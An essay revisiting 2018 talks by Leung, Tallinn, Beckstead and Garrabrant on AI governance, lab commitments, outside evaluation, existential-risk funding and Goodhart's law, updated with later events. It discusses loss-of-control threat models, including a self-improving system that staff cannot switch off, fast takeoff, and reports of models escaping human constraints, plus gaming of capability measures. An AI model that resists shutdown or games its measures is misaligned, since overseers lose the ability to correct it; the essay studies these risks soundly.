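Leung's most recent evidence of public pressure was the backlash against Google, Amazon and Microsoft over work for the US government. In April 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which used AI to process video from drones. In March 2018 news broke that Google was one of the contractors. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned. In early June Google said it would not renew the contract. On 7 June, the day before the San Francisco conference opened, it published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract and cited the principles, though it also lacked some of the required government certifications.

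Leung was not convinced that this would last. In the London question session, she recalled that at the previous conference she had been "pretty skeptical" that researchers inside companies could affect company strategy. She probably said so in her talk on companies, though it may have been at the workshop with Baum. By October she was still unsure how much hope to take from so few cases. She said some companies cared what the public thought, while others took defence contracts all the time and nobody noticed.

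In the thesis she turned these doubts into predictions. She compared AI with American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, and found a similar pattern in all three. Companies come to dominate a technology as it becomes profitable, and the government becomes mostly a customer. When a rival country or public worry makes control more important, the government uses the law to regain it. In biotechnology, for example, the anthrax attacks of 2001 led to legal restrictions on research that had relied on voluntary good practice.

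From this pattern Leung drew three predictions about AI:

- the US government would use tools such as export controls to restrict companies and researchers
- companies would split into those willing to work on defence and those unwilling
- researchers would lose influence as companies paid for more of the research and the supply of talent grew

Leung already had examples of employees failing to change what their companies did. Amazon kept selling facial recognition to government agencies after its staff protested, and Microsoft kept its contract with the immigration service. She also noted that companies may avoid defence work for reasons other than ethics, such as profit. In 2001 the average return for a successful biotechnology company was 31.8 per cent, against 8.5 per cent for a major defence contractor.

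Leung's prediction about export controls has held up best, since the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Her prediction about researchers also looks good. The best-known victory for employee pressure was Google's pledge not to build weapons, which the company removed from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Companies have split over military work, but not quite as she expected. She thought the most visible companies would refuse it and less visible contractors, such as Raytheon and Anduril, would take it. Google dropped its pledge despite being highly visible, while Anthropic kept its limits and the Pentagon blacklisted it.

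The thesis is hard to reconcile with the more hopeful parts of the London talk. One can believe both that companies should shape the early rules and that governments will take over later, but then the period of company leadership may be short and may end in a crisis. Leung's emphasis had shifted by the time she submitted the thesis. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), she said the field had concentrated on private labs and other organisations that shared its aims, and needed to rebalance.

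### Company commitments and binding rules

Even in London, Leung did not think companies were enough on their own. They cannot pass laws, and she said outside organisations often need to monitor whether they keep their promises. She wanted companies to demonstrate good governance and expected others to follow.

This is partly what happened. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon produced their own. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish and follow such policies. The European code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also asks developers of the most capable ones for a safety framework. Companies worked out a practice and governments made it compulsory, a stronger version of what happened with DNA screening. This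 is the best evidence for her view that companies are well placed to design early rules.

It is weaker evidence that they will keep to those rules when doing so becomes expensive. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The decision may have been reasonable, since a pause by one company may do little for safety if its rivals carry on. But it weakens Leung's claim about incentives more than a broken promise by a careless company would. Anthropic had presented itself as unusually concerned about safety, and the commitments were meant for situations where keeping them would hurt the company.

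The companies have been more willing to give outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. These organisations can publish independently but may have to accept redactions and delays. The arrangements support Leung's point that monitoring needs a third party, and show that companies will sometimes agree to it without a law. However, each company chose its own evaluators and set the terms.

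In the same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block dangerous training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Leung had predicted that companies would try to shape regulation early, and Amodei's proposal is a clear example. It also counts against relying on company leadership, because Amodei, one of the people best placed to provide it, wanted the government to have the power to stop him. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would be writing rules to suit itself. Any law that a leading company helps to design, even a good one, is likely to meet the same suspicion.

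On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a proposal closer to Leung's original idea. They suggested that the labs agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. As a measure, they suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Few people outside the labs could have debated this in such detail, as Leung would have expected. But the labs are also competitors, and any measure they choose will favor some of them over others. The proposal would need someone to settle such disputes and deal with a lab that ignored the result.

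## Jaan Tallinn and Nick Beckstead on AI risk, alignment and funding

Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow the process by which each AI system helps to build the next. Jaan Tallinn had worried about that process for years before he discussed it with Nathan Labenz in San Francisco. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was a founding engineer of Skype, the internet calling service. He left with a fortune and a reputation for practical engineering, and used both to support work on existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or suffers a catastrophe from which it never recovers. He co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees.

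### A lab accident or a slower loss of control

Tallinn was first persuaded by the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier. He had come across it in Eliezer Yudkowsky's posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and credited it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965. The fear is that it would lead to a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI that happens too quickly for people to respond.

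Whether progress would speed up depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose a system doubles in ability and can then do research twice as fast. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, it will take three-quarters as long, and progress will speed up. If it requires three times as much research, it will take 1.5 times as long, and progress will slow down.

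Tallinn had in mind an accident at a lab working on meta-learning, which means training a system to get better at learning. The system would start to improve its own learning, and the staff would find they could no longer turn it off.

By 2018 Tallinn also took a slower scenario seriously. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, might produce systems that match or exceed people but still cannot understand their own workings. He saw no immediate danger of a fast takeoff in that case, but people would no longer be the best planners on the planet, and he expected that to make the world unstable. He admitted that this scenario was messier and less clearly defined. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Holden Karnofsky made a similar but more specific argument that if the world had enough hardware to run tens or hundreds of billions of human-level systems, machines would do most of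 the world's thinking, even if none of them was superintelligent.

Tallinn kept both scenarios because he checked arguments for bugs, as he would a program, and gave an argument "some probability mass" if he found none. He became less certain as more people entered the field with plausible arguments. He missed having one crisp idea of what might go wrong, and had funded a project in Berkeley to reconcile the competing ideas.

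This is a good way to avoid dismissing an idea because of who holds it, but a poor way to estimate a probability. An argument can be free of errors and still rest on an unlikely premise, and a scenario that nobody has argued for gets no probability. The method also depends on how well people search for errors. According to Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, many people in the community became more sceptical of the classic arguments over two or three years, partly because of a 2018 post against fast takeoff by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Yet Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade before.

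Tallinn's two scenarios have since become harder to separate. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents did not need to understand their own workings because they could experiment on other models, much as human researchers do. A system that does not understand itself can therefore still speed up AI research, which Tallinn's slower scenario did not allow for.

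There are also signs that progress is accelerating. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the errors OpenAI's models make in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That figure does not measure how much of the acceleration came from AI doing the research. So far the process has taken months and involved thousands of people, so it does not look much like a sudden accident in one lab.

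### Goodhart's law and alignment

One short technical talk on alignment survives from the conference, and it gives a reason to expect new problems as systems become more capable. In his lightning talk, transcribed by Effective Altruism, Scott Garrabrant considered a goal, V, and a measure of it, U. His subject was how the act of optimising U can break its connection with V, even if U was a good measure to begin with. He described four ways this can happen, with examples from basketball:

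- **Regressional:** height is only partly related to ability, so the tallest candidate will probably not be the best player.
- **Causal:** basketball players tend to be tall, but practising basketball does not make anyone taller.
- **Extremal:** the tallest person in the world has a disease and wears leg braces, so cannot play.
- **Adversarial:** if a team picks players by height, people who want to join have a reason to cheat the measurement.

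Garrabrant considered the regressional problem fairly benign. Suppose that U equals V plus an unrelated error, and that V and the error are normally distributed with the same spread. A candidate who scores ten points above average on U will, on average, be only five points above average on V, because the other five come from the error. Choosing a candidate with a higher U still brings a higher V on average, and anyone who knows the two spreads can correct for the overestimate.

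This reassurance depends on the kind of error in the measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the damage depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such differences are common enough, the highest scores may mostly reflect error. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

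The extremal problem is more worrying for AI. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Abram Demski, describes it as "especially scary" because a system can start to behave very differently with little or no warning. A measure may track the goal across everything a weak system can do, then fail once a stronger system reaches situations nobody has tested. Tallinn made a similar point when Labenz asked about Estonia's digital government. He thought work on systems clever in narrow areas might not carry over to superhuman ones that develop technology themselves.

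The adversarial problem already affects AI governance. For example, Kaplan objected that labs could game a limit based on perplexity. Garrabrant's categories help explain why a measure fails, but his talk offered no method for finding one that would stay reliable under a much stronger optimiser.

### Making the risk respectable

Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy thought effective altruists had been too slow to take up AI. In Effective Altruism's transcript of his conversation with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he said they already had a strong enough case for focusing on the long-term future and should have acted on it more boldly. Progress in AI had since made the danger more tangible, but he thought the main obstacle had been discomfort at doing something so strange. He included himself in this criticism. He believed money spent earlier on building the field would have done more good than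 the last dollars the movement was likely to spend.

He thought the case for working on AI did not depend entirely on distant generations. He estimated that work on AI and on preparing for biological threats compared well with the best ways of helping people in general. He did not give the numbers on stage, and any such estimate depends heavily on the probability of disaster. But the argument matters because it could persuade someone who does not accept that future people count for as much as people alive today.

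Machine learning researchers had been slow to take up alignment too. Beckstead thought this was partly because many of them expected powerful AI to be a long way off, and partly because researchers organise academic fields around problems and methods that have already succeeded. In machine learning, that means writing code and explaining the results. Much of Christiano's work was in blog posts that were "not really shaped like machine learning papers", and such arguments could look like pseudoscience to people in the field. Beckstead thought this resistance was generally useful because it keeps out nonsense. One way around it was to produce results that interested ordinary researchers and also helped with safety.

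Beckstead had once advised people to test an unusual view by seeing how many others they could convince. By 2018 he trusted that test less, because he thought small, odd groups were right more often than he had realised. Tallinn's search for bugs doesn't depend on how popular a view is, but it relies more on one person's judgement.

Tallinn framed the problem in terms of the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without losing respect. He had used his reputation to widen it. Price had heard the arguments about existential risk many times, but wrote in the *New York Times* that he began to take them seriously when someone known for practical software work took them seriously. Tallinn thought people could now discuss some version of AI safety without becoming outcasts. However, the strangest worry about AI that people could raise in respectable settings was still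 that it would put people out of work.

To get further, he had started presenting AI as an environmental risk. People can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, and a rise of a hundred degrees, tiny by astronomical standards, would kill everyone within minutes. An AI that did not need those conditions would have no reason to preserve them. He thought this framing would unite people more easily than a debate about society. The Asilomar Principles, a 2017 set of AI guidelines, included one on human rights that he feared would keep China out, a problem that a promise to protect the environment would not have.

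The weakness of this plan is that AI could change the climate so drastically only after people had lost control of the AI, so a sceptical listener would have to accept the strangest part of the argument before the environmental part made sense. Environmental risks also unite people less reliably than Tallinn suggested, as the Kyoto Protocol showed. China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 without anyone having to present AI as an environmental problem.

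### China and long-term risk

Tallinn had recently given a series of talks in China. He grew up in Soviet Estonia and had not visited the mainland for a decade or two, and it seemed freer than the society he remembered. The AI researchers he met worked on robotics and image classifiers and were proud of being practical. But he also found an eagerness he rarely saw in the West to discuss the long-term, philosophical side of AI.

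Tallinn suggested, half jokingly, treating China as "the grown-up in the room". He said the Chinese took pride in belonging to an old civilisation that thinks long-term, unlike democracies that think four years at a time, and he hoped to use that pride to get them thinking even five or six years ahead. When Labenz mentioned a Chinese scholar's idea that AI could make a planned economy work, Tallinn said that communism had failed because people don't like to work, and that AI would at least remove that problem.

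These were one visitor's impressions, and people who come to hear a foreigner talk about existential risk are not a representative sample of a country. But a far more official source, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, has since published an essay on extreme risk, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The November 2026 essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

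The essay shows that the idea is now acceptable in official Chinese debate, in close to its original form. It is weaker evidence that China will be the responsible party on AI, since a journal article does not restrict any developer. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Those standards will be a better test, especially if they ever require a Chinese company to hold back a model it could sell.

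Tallinn also hoped that technology would help countries cooperate. Satellites had made illegal logging harder to hide, and blockchains let people who do not trust each other agree on a shared record without a central authority. For AI, satellites seem more useful. A blockchain can stop anyone from altering a government's list of its data centres, but it cannot show that the list was complete.

### Tallinn's money

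Because Tallinn was unsure which scenario was right, he gave seed money to capable people who wanted to reduce existential risk, and gave more to those who stuck with it and became productive. He had supported ten to twenty organisations and projects over about ten years. In 2017 he decided to give faster, because he thought the human economy might well not survive human-level AI, so he saw no point in still being rich when it arrived.

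He was working with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research groups, to make his giving more institutional. But he could not easily give BERI more money, because he would then account for too large a share of its budget. Open Philanthropy had the same concern. Karnofsky said in his own fireside chat, transcribed by Effective Altruism, that it was very hesitant to provide more than half of any organisation's budget unless it felt able to hold the group to account alone. With so few large donors, this could leave a good organisation short of money even when its main funder wanted to give more.

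AI risk was a small part of philanthropy in 2018. Open Philanthropy gave away a little over $100 million a year, and Garfinkel said in London that October that only about 5 per cent of its grants went to AI risk. If that was a share of the money, it came to roughly $5 million. Tallinn (2025) reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, though some of it may not have gone to AI. In 2020 he had pledged to give an amount tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether, which came to $42 million for 2024, the pledge's last year.

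Much of his giving now goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund expected to distribute $21.29 million in its second round of 2023 (*SFF Grant & Application Announcements*). In its 2025 round, it recommended $34.33 million, well above the $10–20 million estimated beforehand (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). For 2026, it estimated a total of $20–40 million across all its rounds.

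In the 2025 round, twelve evaluators, including Labenz, estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation. Tallinn specified how far to defer to each evaluator, software combined their judgements, and he could adjust the results. A few enthusiastic evaluators can outweigh the indifference of the rest, so a project can get money without convincing everyone, which resembles how Tallinn handles arguments. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant worked in 2018, received a recommendation of $1.607 million. The three evaluators on one track accounted for $1.561 million of that, and the six on the main track for $46,000.

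The round also addressed Tallinn's old worry about organisations depending too much on him. More than a quarter of the money was pledged to match other people's donations. The recommended grant to GovAI was $756,000, but $696,000 of that depended on GovAI raising money elsewhere. Tallinn described matching as an experiment to help applicants find more donors, because competition for the fund's money had become intense.

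He told Labenz that he gave almost entirely to nonprofits, because anyone trying to optimise for two things, such as profit and the good of the world, will not do very well at either. The 2025 recommendations mostly fit this, with a few exceptions, such as $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio. He also thought that companies planning to do basic AI research and then profit from it almost never succeeded. He said the best work on capabilities had come from universities or from protected units inside rich companies. Google DeepMind fits that description, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now among the leaders, do not.

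Tallinn has a stake in Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. He must have acquired it after his conversation with Labenz. The investment does not contradict his advice on grants, and any profits could pay for more of them. But it gives him a financial interest in a company that faces the conflict he described, as its decision to drop its pause commitments suggests. It also complicates his other giving, because the 2025 round recommended $548,000 for METR, which now has staff working inside Anthropic to evaluate it.

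### Careers in labs and government

Beckstead was more concerned about people than money. He thought it an "unfortunate oversight" that so few effective altruists worked on technical safety or policy at OpenAI and DeepMind, given that transformative AI might arrive within 15 or 20 years. These jobs were hard to get, but a very good software engineer might be able to retrain as a research engineer without a doctorate. Wiblin mentioned a developer who had joined OpenAI after a couple of months of training.

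Neither Tallinn nor Beckstead wanted a mass movement. Wiblin raised the danger that amateurs could do harm, and Beckstead strongly agreed. He added that a mediocre project can do damage just by taking the place of a better one. Leung doubted that employees can change what a company does, which is also an objection to the argument for joining labs.

Beckstead's best example was Jason Matheny, an early member of the movement who ran IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Under him, the agency began asking about every new project what would happen if another country acquired the technology, how long that would take, and whether the United States could prepare defences. Beckstead wanted more people to become programme managers there or at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He also suggested studying with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his work on forecasting,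 and applying Tetlock's methods to AI.

Matheny's questions partly answer Leung's doubts about how security officials respond to long-term risk, because they show that an intelligence agency can build such concerns into its routine decisions. But Matheny already held those concerns when he arrived, and he was in charge, so his example is stronger evidence for putting people inside government than for trying to persuade officials from outside.
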